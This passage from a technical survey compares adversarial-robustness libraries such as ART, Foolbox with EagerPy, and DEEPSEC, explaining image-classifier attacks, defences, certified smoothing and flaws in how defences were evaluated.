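| No attack | None | (0.61, 0.42) | (0.60, 0.40) | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| True derivative of squeezing | (0, 0) | (0.61, 0.42) | (0.60, 0.40) | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| Squeezing treated as the identity | (−1.85, 0.93) | (0.49, 0.54) | (0.47, 0.53) | −0.40 | 0.40 |

With the true derivative, the attack leaves the input unchanged, so the defence looks perfect. In the last row, the program treats the defence as the identity function on the backward pass, as AdverTorch's wrapper can, and the attack changes the predicted class.

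This method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), is ART's default for preprocessors. It works well for squeezing because the filter preserves the average effect of a change. If an attack raises many pixels by 0.02, about 70% stay on the same level and the change disappears. The other 30% cross to the next level and rise by 0.067, so the average rise is still 0.02 if the original values are spread evenly between levels. The filter is a better defence on MNIST, where most pixels are exactly black, because raising a value of 0 by less than 1/15 has no effect.

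The identity is a poorer approximation for other filters. Spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it. A small change to the central pixel usually makes no difference, because the median comes from one of its neighbours, but the NumPy version assigns the gradient to the central pixel anyway. ART also has PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 versions of this filter, which let the framework trace the gradient to the pixel that supplied the median. The same defence can therefore look stronger with a wrapper that uses the NumPy version, only because the attack has worse gradients.

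Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, ten by default, with more ones for brighter pixels. The gradient then has ten values for each original pixel, so it can't be passed back unchanged, and the defence needs its own approximation. ART replaces each step with a ramp that rises with the pixel's value, which lets the gradient through for the levels the pixel has passed. The code runs with any wrapper, but the network needs a larger input layer and has to be trained on the encoded images.

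A user who adds a new filter can supply both directions:

```
class MyFilter(Preprocessor):
    def __call__(self, x, y=None):
        return my_filter(x), y

    def estimate_gradient(self, x, grad):
        return my_backward_step(x, grad)
```

If the user leaves out the second method, ART uses the identity. This is convenient, but it can mislead when someone combines several filters. Each poor approximation makes the gradient less accurate and the attack weaker, so measured robustness may rise with every filter added even if an attacker with better approximations would do as well as before.

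### Adversarial training

ART's *art.defences.trainer* describes a general `AdversarialTrainer` that works with any wrapper that supplies loss gradients. It replaces some of the examples in each batch, half by default, with adversarial ones and then trains the model through the wrapper's `fit` method. If the user supplies several attacks, the trainer uses a different one for each batch. It passes any other training options to the framework unchanged, so users still have to write those options for that framework.

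This trainer can go wrong without raising an error. Every attack object holds the wrapper of the model it attacks, so if the user created the attack for a different copy of the model, the trainer uses examples transferred from that copy, which are usually weaker. With an attack such as DeepFool, which has no perturbation budget, some of the training examples may be little more than noise.

A second shared trainer follows the method of Mądry and colleagues. Its defaults, an epsilon of 8 and a step size of 2, are for CIFAR-10 images with pixels from 0 to 255. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 8 puts no limit on the attack, and a single step of 2 pushes nearly every pixel to 0 or 1. The defaults for ART's certified trainers are for MNIST images with pixels from 0 to 1, so users cannot assume one scale for the whole module.

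The third shared trainer, DP-InstaHide, combines data augmentation with random noise. The remaining six work only with PyTorch.

Copying data to and from NumPy is not enough to explain this. By default, the Mądry trainer runs for 205 epochs, with seven attack steps for each batch of 128 images, which comes to about 561,000 attack steps on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Copying the batch to the GPU and its gradient back at each step would move about 1.8 terabytes, which takes roughly three minutes at 10 gigabytes per second. Format conversions and NumPy arithmetic add more time, but the whole training run takes hours.

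The newer trainers need features the shared wrapper interface does not provide. Adversarial Weight Perturbation changes the model's weights as well as its inputs during training, and limits the weight change in proportion to the size of the weights. It therefore needs a second copy of the model and direct access to the parameters. TRADES adds a term to the loss that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness, so it needs control of the loss and the update step.

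ART added Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OAAT) in version 1.17.0. The method is meant for larger perturbation budgets, at which an attack may change what a person would see in the image. ART's version takes the model, a copy for perturbing the weights, another network that compares images by the activations they produce inside it, and a list of models with averaged weights. It also changes the optimiser's learning rate during training. Developers could add a method for each of these operations to a shared interface, but they would then have to write and test each one for every framework.

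"Fast is Better than Free" is a form of adversarial training that takes less computation than the standard form. The toolbox has a general base class for it, intended for separate versions in different frameworks, but the documentation lists only a PyTorch version. According to the same page, the method is sensitive to data augmentation, gradient clipping and the learning-rate schedule. A TensorFlow version with slightly different settings could therefore produce a weaker model even if its code had no bugs.

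### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains a second model on the first model's probabilities instead of the original labels. For an image of a 7, the new labels might be 88% for "7" and 12% for "1", from which the second model can learn that the two digits look alike. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced the method as a way to make a network's predictions vary more smoothly around its training examples.

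The original method also divides the logits by a temperature *T* before applying softmax, in both models:

`probabilities = softmax(Z(x) / T)`

After training, the temperature goes back to 1. Suppose *T* was 20 and, at that temperature, the second model learned to give the correct one of two classes a probability of 88%. The gap between its logits divided by 20 is then about 2, so the gap is about 40. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the wrong class is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1, and the loss gradient is zero or close to it. A gradient attack on the loss may therefore fail, even though the model is no harder to fool.

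The three attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found adversarial examples for every image tried on distilled networks. One reason is that these attacks work on the logits, where a large gap between values does not make the gradient vanish. According to the paper, distillation had been reported to reduce the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

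Distillation is fairly easy to move between frameworks because the second model only needs the first model's predictions to train on. A Keras model could even be trained on the predictions of a PyTorch model. ART's *art.defences.transformer.evasion* accepts any wrapper, provided that the second model's loss can use probabilities as labels. The PyTorch wrapper can convert one-hot labels to class numbers, which would discard the extra information in the probabilities if it were applied to them, so users should check that it isn't.

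ART's version of defensive distillation has no temperature setting. Users who want the original defence must build the temperature into their own models, so two people who both report using ART's defensive distillation may have tested different methods.

The other transformers can be harder to move between frameworks. ART's *art.defences.transformer.poisoning* lists two defences against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. STRIP accepts any wrapper and returns a protected version of it. Neural Cleanse is also typed to accept any wrapper, but it returns a Keras-specific class. A user therefore can't tell from the type of the first argument alone whether a defence is framework-neutral.

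### Detecting poisoned data and adversarial inputs

In an example from IBM Research, an attacker poisons the training data for a road-sign classifier so that it reads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note as a speed-limit sign. The model works normally on other images, so the attack does not show up in its test accuracy.

Activation clustering looks for such images in the training data. The network gives the poisoned stop signs and the real speed-limit signs the same label, but it does so for different reasons, which may be visible in its inner layers. The defence in ART's *art.defences.detector.poison* works as follows:

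1. Run the training images through the trained network and record the activations of an inner layer.
2. Group the activations by label and reduce each one to a few dimensions.
3. Split each group into clusters, normally two, using the k-means algorithm.
4. Mark a cluster as suspicious because it is small or because of its distance from other clusters.

A user can then have ART recheck the suspicious clusters, correct the labels and continue training. Apart from calls to the wrapper's `get_activations` and `fit` methods, the work is ordinary NumPy, so the method works with any neural-network wrapper. It does not work with a random forest, which has no layers.

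ART's simplest rule marks the smaller cluster as poisoned, but k-means splits a class into two clusters even if none of its images are poisoned. If a clean class of 5,000 images splits into 3,000 and 2,000, the rule would flag 2,000 good images. It also picks the wrong cluster if the poisoned images outnumber the clean ones.

Two of ART's other poison detectors accept any wrapper. One of them, Reject on Negative Impact, trains models with and without suspicious data and compares their accuracy. It needs only training and prediction, so it also works with a random forest, but the repeated training takes a lot of compute for a large network.

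ART's *art.defences.detector.evasion* module has three detectors for adversarial inputs. One is a separate neural network that learns to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones. The other two examine the activations at a chosen layer of the protected model.

Running PGD against the classifier and then passing the results to the detector is not a fair test, because the attack takes no account of the detector. An informed attacker would try to fool both. If *s(x)* is the detector's score for "adversarial", the attack can follow

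`sign(∇ₓL(x, y) − λ · ∇ₓs(x))`

where λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. Wrappers help here. The classifier could be a Keras model and the detector a PyTorch one, and the two gradients would still arrive as NumPy arrays that the tester can combine. This works for the first detector, which takes the image itself. For a detector that reads activations, the tester also needs the derivative of the inner layer with respect to the image, which the shared interface doesn't supply.

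### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives the exact guarantee for randomised smoothing, which returns the most frequent answer over many noisy copies of an input. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the model predicts the most common class with probability *p* greater than one half, then no change with an ℓ2 length below

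`R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)`

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.95, for example, *R* is about 0.82. The guarantee holds against every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

The program cannot know *p* exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from a number of noisy copies. If all *n* copies receive the same answer and the user accepts a failure probability of α, the limit is α^(1/*n*). With ART's default values of 0.001 for α and 0.1 for σ, 32 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.086, while 100,000 copies can certify up to 0.38. A small certified radius may therefore only mean that the tester used too few copies. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) presents new methods for improving these estimates, with experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of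 photographs.

Smoothing makes no assumptions about the model's architecture and needs only predictions, so it should be one of the easiest defences to share. ART 1.0 offered it as a general wrapper for neural networks. The module *art.estimators.certification.randomized_smoothing* now has separate classes for PyTorch and TensorFlow 2, each built on that framework's own wrapper. These classes also handle training and gradients, which is useful because a model usually has to train on noisy images to classify them well. But a JAX or scikit-learn user who wants only the predictions and the certified radius has to rewrite the sampling loop, even though that loop needs only a prediction function.

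The guarantee holds only for small changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reports its ImageNet results as certified accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee at the given radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

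By comparison, a common budget for max-norm attacks on small images is 8 out of 255 per value. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by that amount makes a change with an ℓ2 length of about 12, four times the largest radius in the table. The certificate does not cover changes this large, so such an attack might or might not succeed.

### Broken defences in the catalogue

Many of the defences that ART offers have failed against attackers who took them into account. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues attacked another 13 defences. A long list of defences can suggest protection that the software does not give.

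As early as 2018, IBM Research acknowledged that attackers can bypass a defence if they know about it, and called studying such attackers a key next step. ART's documentation refers users of JPEG compression, PixelDefend, thermometer encoding and total variance minimisation to the paper by Athalye and colleagues. Total variance minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels and rebuilds a simpler image from them.

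The warnings are inconsistent, however. Ten of the 16 preprocessors carry one, but the page for defensive distillation does not. It still describes the result as a "robuster classifier", years after Carlini and Wagner broke the defence on every image they tried. HEART's *How to Create Defenses* imports distillation, JPEG compression and total variance minimisation alongside adversarial training. Someone following such a guide could easily think all four are comparable options.

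Broken defences are still worth keeping in a library because researchers need them to test new attacks and to serve as baselines for new defences. If everyone uses the same code, a difference in results is less likely to come from a different version of JPEG compression. Because ART uses BPDA by default, testers normally attack through the filter, whereas a home-made NumPy filter would block the gradient. The obvious place to add a better gradient approximation is `estimate_gradient`.

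Defaults cannot replace an adaptive attack, which requires someone to work out how a particular defence might fail and design an attack for it. No general library can fully automate this. ART's collection is valuable for testing defences, but the documentation should separate the historical baselines from methods that a developer might reasonably deploy.

Few methods are worth deploying. Stronger attacks often break defences that come without guarantees, according to *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*. In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues name three classes of defence that have proved resilient to evasion attacks: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves limits on how a model can behave. Adversarial training has no guarantee of its own. According to ART's documentation, it is promising, but each case needs careful evaluation.

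Unfortunately, these are among the hardest defences to share. ART's input filters work in almost every framework but have a poor record, while most of its trainers and both of its methods for bounding a network's outputs require PyTorch. Filters are easy to move between frameworks, and easy to get round, partly because they leave the vulnerable model unchanged. A TensorFlow 2 team can still use the shared PGD trainer and the TensorFlow version of randomised smoothing. A JAX team could use the same trainer if its wrapper supplied both `fit` and `loss_gradient`, but it would have to write the smoothing loop itself.

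## One tensor interface for all frameworks: Foolbox and EagerPy

When Foolbox began in 2017, it put a wrapper around each model that exchanged NumPy arrays with the attacks. ART adopted much the same design a year later. In 2020 Foolbox's developers, a group in Tübingen, Germany, rewrote the attacks with their own library, EagerPy, so that the same attack code could work directly on PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX tensors.

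### The NumPy version

Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) built *Foolbox* because the code for most known attacks was unavailable or worked in only one framework, and because implementations of the same attack varied too much to compare. They wrote each attack once and added a small interface for each framework to supply predictions and gradients. The paper lists six frameworks: TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras, MXNet, Theano and Lasagne (a layer library for Theano).

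Foolbox's `CompositeModel` also took predictions from one model and gradients from another. A tester could use it for a transfer attack, or to attack a model that rounds its inputs, taking the gradients from a copy without the rounding.

Foolbox originally measured robustness by the smallest change that fools the model, averaged over many inputs:

`R = average over x of [ min over δ of d(x, x + δ) ]`

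Here *d* is a distance, and the minimum is taken over changes that make the input adversarial. An attack can find a successful change, but it can't show that no smaller one exists. Rauber and colleagues therefore recommended running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change found for each input. The size of that change is still only an upper bound on the true minimum.

The attacks tuned their settings automatically to find this minimum. Foolbox's fast gradient sign method, for instance, searched for the smallest step that changed the prediction, so the user didn't have to supply an epsilon. For the two-input model in the normalisation example, it would find a step of about 0.1. Foolbox also divided distances by the width of the valid input range to make results on different pixel scales comparable.

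The developers took some of the risks of a neutral library seriously from the start. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*, version 0.9.0 corrected how gradients passed through normalisation and added numerical gradient tests. But version 2.4.0 still had to fix PyTorch gradients that made DeepFool work incorrectly on batches of more than one image. The bug did not affect other frameworks, so for a time the same attack code gave different results depending on the model's framework.

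### Why the developers rewrote it

Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) write in *Foolbox Native* that the original Foolbox worked across frameworks but was slow as a result, and that ART, whose design they trace to Foolbox, made the same trade-off. AdverTorch had gained speed by supporting only PyTorch. Rauber and colleagues wanted that speed without giving up the other frameworks, and described Foolbox 3 as the first robustness library that was "both fast and framework-agnostic".

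Their paper gives no timings to support this. *Foolbox*, the library's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), describes version 3 as "much faster" than versions 1 and 2 and refers readers to a comparison in the code repository.

Any such comparison reflects more than the switch from NumPy, because Foolbox 1 attacked one image at a time and version 2 introduced batches. Suppose a network needs 5 milliseconds to compute a gradient for one image and 30 milliseconds for a batch of 32. Processing the 32 images separately takes 160 milliseconds per step, so batching saves 130. Avoiding NumPy saves about 4 milliseconds of copying at the transfer rate assumed for ART, plus the time for arithmetic on the CPU. Batching was therefore probably the larger improvement over version 1.

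The new attacks also did less work than the old ones. According to the documentation for the prototype, *foolbox-native*, the old Foolbox searched for the smallest perturbation and guaranteed that the images it returned were adversarial. The prototype dropped that guarantee and left users to check the results. In version 3, an attack also returns a success flag for each image.

Foolbox 3 accepts a list of epsilons and returns results for each. The example on PyPI runs PGD at eight values from 0 to 1. PGD needs a fixed epsilon, so Foolbox repeats the attack for every value. At 40 steps per run, the eight runs require 320 gradient computations per batch.

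The old and new versions of Foolbox can use different measures for the same model's robustness. If the smallest changes that fool the model on four images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10, the old measure gives an average of 0.0425. At an epsilon of 0.03, the new measure gives a robust accuracy of 50%, because two of the four images need a larger change. A tester can calculate robust accuracy from the individual distances but can't recover the distances from a single robust accuracy figure.

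### How EagerPy works

EagerPy defines an abstract tensor class that lists the operations every tensor must support, and each framework has its own subclass. An EagerPy tensor holds a reference to the framework's native tensor and passes each operation on to the framework, so the data stays where it was, usually on the GPU.

This function computes the ℓ2 norm of a tensor from any of the frameworks:

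```
import eagerpy as ep

def l2_length(t):
    wrapped = ep.astensor(t)
    squares = wrapped.square()
    total = squares.sum()
    return total.sqrt().raw
```

If `t` is a PyTorch tensor containing (1, 2, 3), the function runs as follows:

1. `astensor` recognises the PyTorch tensor and puts it inside a `PyTorchTensor` object without copying the data.
2. `square` has PyTorch compute (1, 4, 9) and wraps the result in a new object.
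3. `sum` does the same and gives 14.
4. `sqrt` gives about 3.74.
5. `raw` takes the native PyTorch tensor out of its wrapper and returns it.

The steps are the same for a JAX array, except that JAX does the arithmetic. EagerPy adds a few Python calls and small objects to each operation, but these take little time compared with running an image network.

Gradients are harder to unify because the frameworks compute them in such different ways. EagerPy copies JAX's approach, in which the programmer supplies a function and a point:

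```
def f(x):
    return x.square().sum()

value, grad = ep.value_and_grad(f, x)
```

At (1, 2, 3), the value is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The derivative of each square is twice the number, so the gradient is (2, 4, 6). Both results are EagerPy tensors. The function being differentiated must also take and return EagerPy tensors, so `l2_length` would not work here without removing the final `.raw`.

For JAX, EagerPy can use the framework's own function. For PyTorch, it has to build an equivalent, which in outline looks like this:

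```
def value_and_grad(f, x):
    x = x.clone().requires_grad_()
    loss = f(x)
    loss.backward()
    return loss.detach(), x.grad
```

The copy in the first line gives every call a fresh tensor with no stored gradient, so a PGD loop can't accidentally add up gradients from earlier steps. The TensorFlow version opens a tape and watches the input, which prevents another mistake people make when they write this code by hand. Neither version clears the gradients that PyTorch leaves on the network's weights.

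With these tools, a PGD step needs only a few lines. Here `model` is Foolbox's wrapper, `x0` is the original image and `y` holds the labels:

```
def loss(x):
    return ep.crossentropy(model(x), y).sum()

_, g = ep.value_and_grad(loss, x)
x = x + step * g.sign()
x = x0 + ep.clip(x - x0, -eps, eps)
x = ep.clip(x, 0, 1)
```

Foolbox 3 still wraps the model, but with a simpler wrapper that records the input range, handles normalisation and returns predictions. The wrapper needs no separate methods for loss gradients and class gradients, because an attack can define any function of the predictions and differentiate it.

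ART's NumPy version of the adversarial patch attack only approximates the patch's gradient. An EagerPy version could compute the exact gradient by including the patch's rotation in the differentiated function, but the rotation would first have to be built from operations that EagerPy offers.

### Making the frameworks agree

Giving operations the same name is of little use if they behave differently. For example, PyTorch's `mean` fails on integers, while NumPy's converts them to floating-point numbers first. According to EagerPy's changelog, reproduced by Safety CLI, EagerPy's `mean` originally required floating-point numbers only with PyTorch and TensorFlow. The developers extended this requirement to every framework and replaced the crash with a proper error message.

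EagerPy also makes conversion to NumPy consistent across frameworks. A NumPy array obtained from a PyTorch tensor in main memory shares that memory, so writing to the array also changes the tensor. JAX arrays cannot be changed at all. EagerPy now returns a read-only NumPy array for every framework, which prevents code from working with one framework but silently altering data with another.

The developers enforce such rules with shared tests. According to Safety CLI's copy of the changelog, they rewrote the whole test suite to remove duplicate code for individual frameworks. A shared test applies the same operation to a tensor from each framework and checks the results against the expected answer or NumPy's result. A new subclass has to pass the same tests as existing subclasses.

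Agreement between frameworks doesn't prove that an answer is right. According to the changelog, `ep.mean` once returned the sum instead of the mean. The mistake was in the common function, so it presumably affected every framework, and a test that only compared frameworks would have missed it. The developers fixed it in the release that raised test coverage from 99% to 100%. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, so even full coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests check every result.

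The attacks need separate tests. Foolbox 3.3.2 added a version of PGD that was supposed to use Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. According to the release notes for version 3.3.3, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the attack did not actually use Adam. It ran the wrong algorithm, even though every tensor operation may have been correct in every framework.

Version 3.3.3 also began checking that input images lie within the model's stated range. The check catches pixels from 0 to 255 passed to a model with a range of 0 to 1, but not the reverse mistake, because values from 0 to 1 are also valid on the larger scale. The prototype's TensorFlow example uses a range of 0 to 255 and the user has to multiply epsilon by 255, so the automatic scaling of the 2017 version is gone.

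### What a shared tensor interface leaves out

EagerPy works only with frameworks that run each operation immediately, which excludes Theano and TensorFlow 1's static graphs. Foolbox supported six frameworks in 2017 but only three in version 3. The prototype could still run models from other frameworks through the old Foolbox wrappers, but according to *foolbox-native* this made them slower. Dropping old frameworks was a reasonable trade-off in 2020, when TensorFlow had already adopted eager execution and Theano was no longer in development.

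Eager code can still benefit from compilation. The EagerPy 0.30.0 changelog lists small changes to support compiling TensorFlow code. An attack that stops as soon as every image fools the model is harder to compile, because the number of steps depends on the data.

Models other than neural networks fit this interface less well. EagerPy supports NumPy, so a user could present a random forest as a function that takes an array and returns scores, and run a decision-based attack on it. But NumPy has no automatic differentiation, so `value_and_grad` doesn't work with it. The interface also has no equivalent of ART's `get_trees`, which some methods need to examine the structure of a tree model. ART's wrappers are the better choice for this kind of model.

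A third limit is that EagerPy offers only the operations that someone has mapped to every framework. Version 0.30.0 added `topk`, which finds the largest values in a tensor, and `slogdet`, which computes the logarithm of a determinant; outside contributors are thanked for both in the notes reproduced by Safety CLI. If an attack needs a missing operation, its developer can extract the native tensor with `raw` and call the framework directly, but must then write that part once per framework.

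Another option is to return to NumPy. Foolbox's Brendel–Bethge attack, which follows the boundary between two classes to find a small perturbation, uses Numba, a compiler for NumPy-style Python code. Part of the attack therefore runs outside EagerPy, although the release notes for version 3.0.0 describe all the code as running natively in the three frameworks.

### Could a training defence work this way?

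Foolbox supplies attacks but no defences of its own. Its model zoo, added in version 1.8.0, loads other people's models and defences from code repositories. Users can test an input filter by building it into the network, but they have to write the filter and any substitute gradient in the network's own framework.

Adversarial training could share more code than this. The attack already works in all three frameworks, so a basic training loop would look like this:

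```
for x, y in batches:
    _, x_adv, _ = attack(fmodel, x, y, epsilons=0.03)
    train_step(x_adv, y)
```

Only `train_step`, which computes the loss and updates the weights, would need a separate version for each framework. In PyTorch, the wrapper refers to the network being trained, so each attack uses the latest weights. In JAX, the parameters are separate from the model's code, so the program has to make sure the wrapper uses the updated ones, or the attack will keep targeting an earlier version of the network. The PyTorch program also has to switch the network to inference mode for the attack and back to training mode for the update.

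TRADES, one of the defences that ART offers only for PyTorch, could share its loss as well. Its extra term penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and an adversarial one:

`loss = cross-entropy(Z(x), y) + β · KL(p(x), p(x_adv))`

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and β sets the weight of the new term. EagerPy has a function for this divergence. Since each operation runs in the native framework, that framework can differentiate the loss with respect to the weights too.

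Adversarial Weight Perturbation would be harder to implement with EagerPy, because EagerPy has no common way to access a network's weights. Its developers would have to define one, along with common optimisers and learning-rate schedules, which would amount to building a training framework.

A shared tensor interface could therefore cover the attack and the loss of many training defences, but not the weight update. A defence with one shared loss and three short update functions is still easier to maintain than three full versions, although the training settings could differ between frameworks.

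### Later attempts at a common interface

The Python array API standard, first published in 2021, addresses the same problem for a much wider audience. It specifies the names, arguments and behaviour of common array functions. If a framework follows the standard, code can get the framework's functions from an array and call `sum` or `sqrt` without a wrapper such as EagerPy. Each framework's maintainers provide the common interface that EagerPy's developers had to build from outside. But the standard has no gradient function, and TensorFlow's main functions still use different names, so an attack library would have to add its own `value_and_grad` and some way to support TensorFlow.

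DLPack is a standard for passing a tensor from one framework to another without copying its data. It could speed up the adapters that let an attack written in one framework run on a model written in another. For instance, AutoAttack's TensorFlow adapter converts the model's output to NumPy before turning it into a PyTorch tensor, but with DLPack the data could stay on the GPU.

DLPack passes a tensor's values between frameworks but not the record of how the original framework computed them, so automatic differentiation can't continue from one framework to the other. The adapter still has to pass the derivative back separately, as CleverHans' PyTorch converter did.

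Keras 3 comes closest to a common interface for defences. Its `keras.ops` module contains the NumPy functions and neural-network functions such as softmax and convolution. According to Keras, layers, losses and optimisers written only with these functions work with TensorFlow, JAX and PyTorch. A developer could therefore write an input filter or a defensive layer once for all three frameworks. This is harder with EagerPy because it has no layers.

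| Interface | What it shares | Input gradients | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EagerPy | Tensor operations | One common function | Not covered |
| Array API standard | Array functions and their behaviour | Not covered | Not covered |
| DLPack | Data in memory | Not covered | Not covered |
| Keras 3 | Tensor operations, layers, losses, optimisers | Separate code for each backend | Common standard routine |

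Keras 3 still leaves gradients to the backend. For custom training loops, its developers direct users to `jax.grad`, TensorFlow's tape or PyTorch's own tools. The example in *writing a custom training loop in jax* runs only with the JAX backend. *Migrating Keras 2 code to multi-backend Keras 3* (Sreepathihalli, 2023) likewise tells developers to convert a custom training step before using it with several backends.

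For basic adversarial training, a user can generate the adversarial batch first and pass it to Keras's standard training method instead of writing a custom training step. More complicated defences need separate gradient code for each backend but can share nearly everything else. The model has to be a Keras model, whereas EagerPy accepts any network that runs in one of the frameworks it supports.

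A program also has to choose its Keras backend before loading the library and can't change it afterwards. With EagerPy, one program can attack a PyTorch model and a JAX model side by side, while with Keras each model needs its own program. According to Keras, its backends differ by about one part in ten million per function call, apart from random numbers and a few known cases. One is average pooling, which combines neighbouring values and can treat the edges of an image differently in PyTorch. This affected one of the 40 image models that come with Keras.

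Foolbox still uses EagerPy. DepScope, a site that tracks software packages, lists EagerPy, NumPy and SciPy, but not Keras, among the latest release's dependencies. ART's shared attacks exchange data through NumPy. For a new library, `keras.ops` with a short gradient function for each backend would probably be a better starting point than EagerPy, because `keras.ops` covers more operations and a much larger project maintains it.

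### Maintenance

Development of both Foolbox and EagerPy has nearly stopped. The latest version of Foolbox, 3.3.4, came out on 4 March 2024. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms counted no commits in the previous year, although it recorded some repository activity on 3 December 2025. Rauber made about 71% of Foolbox's 1,437 commits, so the project depended even more on him than CleverHans did on its two main authors.

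The latest version of EagerPy, 0.30.0, is even older. Rauber and colleagues released it on 8 August 2021, and the last recorded change to EagerPy's repository was in March 2023. The README lists PyTorch 1.4, TensorFlow 2.1 and JAX 0.1.57 as the versions used for testing. Foolbox's tests use somewhat newer versions, PyTorch 1.10, TensorFlow 2.6 and JAX 0.2.17, but these are also several years out of date.

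People still use Foolbox, which had 13,827 downloads in the month before Ecosyste.ms collected its figures, about half as many as ART. Its developers expect newer framework versions to work, and many attacks rely only on basic operations that rarely change. But Foolbox depends on EagerPy to recognise each framework's tensors, and EagerPy's recognition of JAX arrays has broken before and was fixed in version 0.30.0. If a framework changes in a way that EagerPy can't handle, every Foolbox attack may fail on models built with that framework. A small correction to EagerPy could repair them all if someone is available to release it.

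## Whether libraries give the same result: DEEPSEC and AttackBench

Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) built *DEEPSEC* to compare attacks and defences on equal terms. They rewrote published methods in PyTorch behind one interface and tested 16 attacks against 13 defended models, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model and pick test images at random.
2. Run each attack on that model and save the adversarial images.
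3. Train a defended version of the model with each defence.
4. Show the saved images to the defended models and count the mistakes.

Ling and colleagues concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective. Carlini (2019) disputed nearly all of this in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*. He checked four of the attacks and one defence, and found at least one serious fault in each. DEEPSEC used a single framework, so differences between frameworks can't explain the faults.

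### What was wrong with DEEPSEC

The table shows DEEPSEC's attack success rates on MNIST alongside the figures Carlini compared them with. An attack's success rate is the share of images on which it fools the model. The basic iterative method is closely related to PGD, and JSMA changes a few influential pixels.

| Attack | DEEPSEC | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own version, on DEEPSEC's model |
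| JSMA | 76% | 95% | CleverHans' version |
| Basic iterative method | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published results |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published results |

The first row is the best evidence of a bug, because both versions attacked the same model. In an unfinished draft of the critique, Carlini has not found the cause but describes checking that two copies of the model agreed, which makes a conversion mistake unlikely. The last two rows are weaker evidence because the earlier results came from other models.

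Carlini checked one defence, adversarial training with PGD. Mądry and colleagues trained a large network on adversarial examples only, for 83 epochs. DEEPSEC's version mixed in clean images, used a small network and stopped after 20 epochs. Ling and colleagues found that a weaker form of adversarial training did better than PGD training, the reverse of earlier results. Carlini thought the differences in training might explain this result.

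The main conclusion would have been unsupported even if the attack code had been correct. The saved images came from attacks on the undefended model, so step 4 measured only whether adversarial examples transfer from one model to another. A defence can do well in such a test just by differing from the original model.

DEEPSEC also ranked defences by their average result over all attacks, although an attacker will choose the attack that works best. Suppose one defence keeps 90% accuracy against nine attacks and 0% against a tenth, while another keeps 60% against all ten. The first has the better average, 81%, but gives no protection against an attacker who uses the tenth. The averages also mixed attacks under different norms, with about half the weight on max-norm attacks, 45% on ℓ2 and 5% on ℓ0, so they don't correspond to any real attacker.

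DEEPSEC tested attacks against defended models using only the images on which each attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, so some comparisons between attacks used different sets of images. LLC, a one-step attack that tries to make the model predict the class it rated least likely, had 134 such images out of 1,000, while its stronger iterative version had all 1,000. Against PGD training, LLC's success rate was 39% and the iterative version's was only 16.3%, but LLC had succeeded on about 52 images and the iterative version on 163.

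Ling and colleagues gave no error bars. When Carlini ran their fast gradient sign code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If two attacks both vary that much, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 9.6 points, and gaps of up to about 19 points could be due to chance.

Some of DEEPSEC's perturbation budgets were too large for a meaningful test of robustness. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, a max-norm budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image solid grey, and DEEPSEC used budgets up to 0.6. A larger budget should never lower an attack's success rate, yet DEEPSEC reported a lower rate on MNIST at 0.6 than at 0.2. A library's developers could check for such drops automatically.

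### The reply

Carlini had raised these problems on GitHub before the conference. In the thread *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), the owner of the DEEPSEC repository replied that the paper had stated early on its assumption that the attacker knows the model but not that a defence may be in place. The owner added that an adaptive attack depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. Users who wanted to attack the defended models could load them in place of the original.

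Running an unmodified PGD attack directly on each defended model takes no special skill, so the point about skill, though fair, doesn't answer the objection. If loading a different model file is enough, the missing experiment would have taken little work. Carlini replied that the paper should state the limitation in the abstract and next to every general claim. A speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work against white-box attacks.

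According to the repository's front page, the code was later restructured to make it easier to read and adapt, but the page lists no corrections. The repository last changed on 21 May 2019 and still had 15 open issues, according to Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC*. Carlini advised comparing any rewritten attack with an existing implementation, and CleverHans already had correct versions of the methods he checked. This is the strongest argument for CleverHans' original aim of providing a trusted reference version.

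### How AttackBench works

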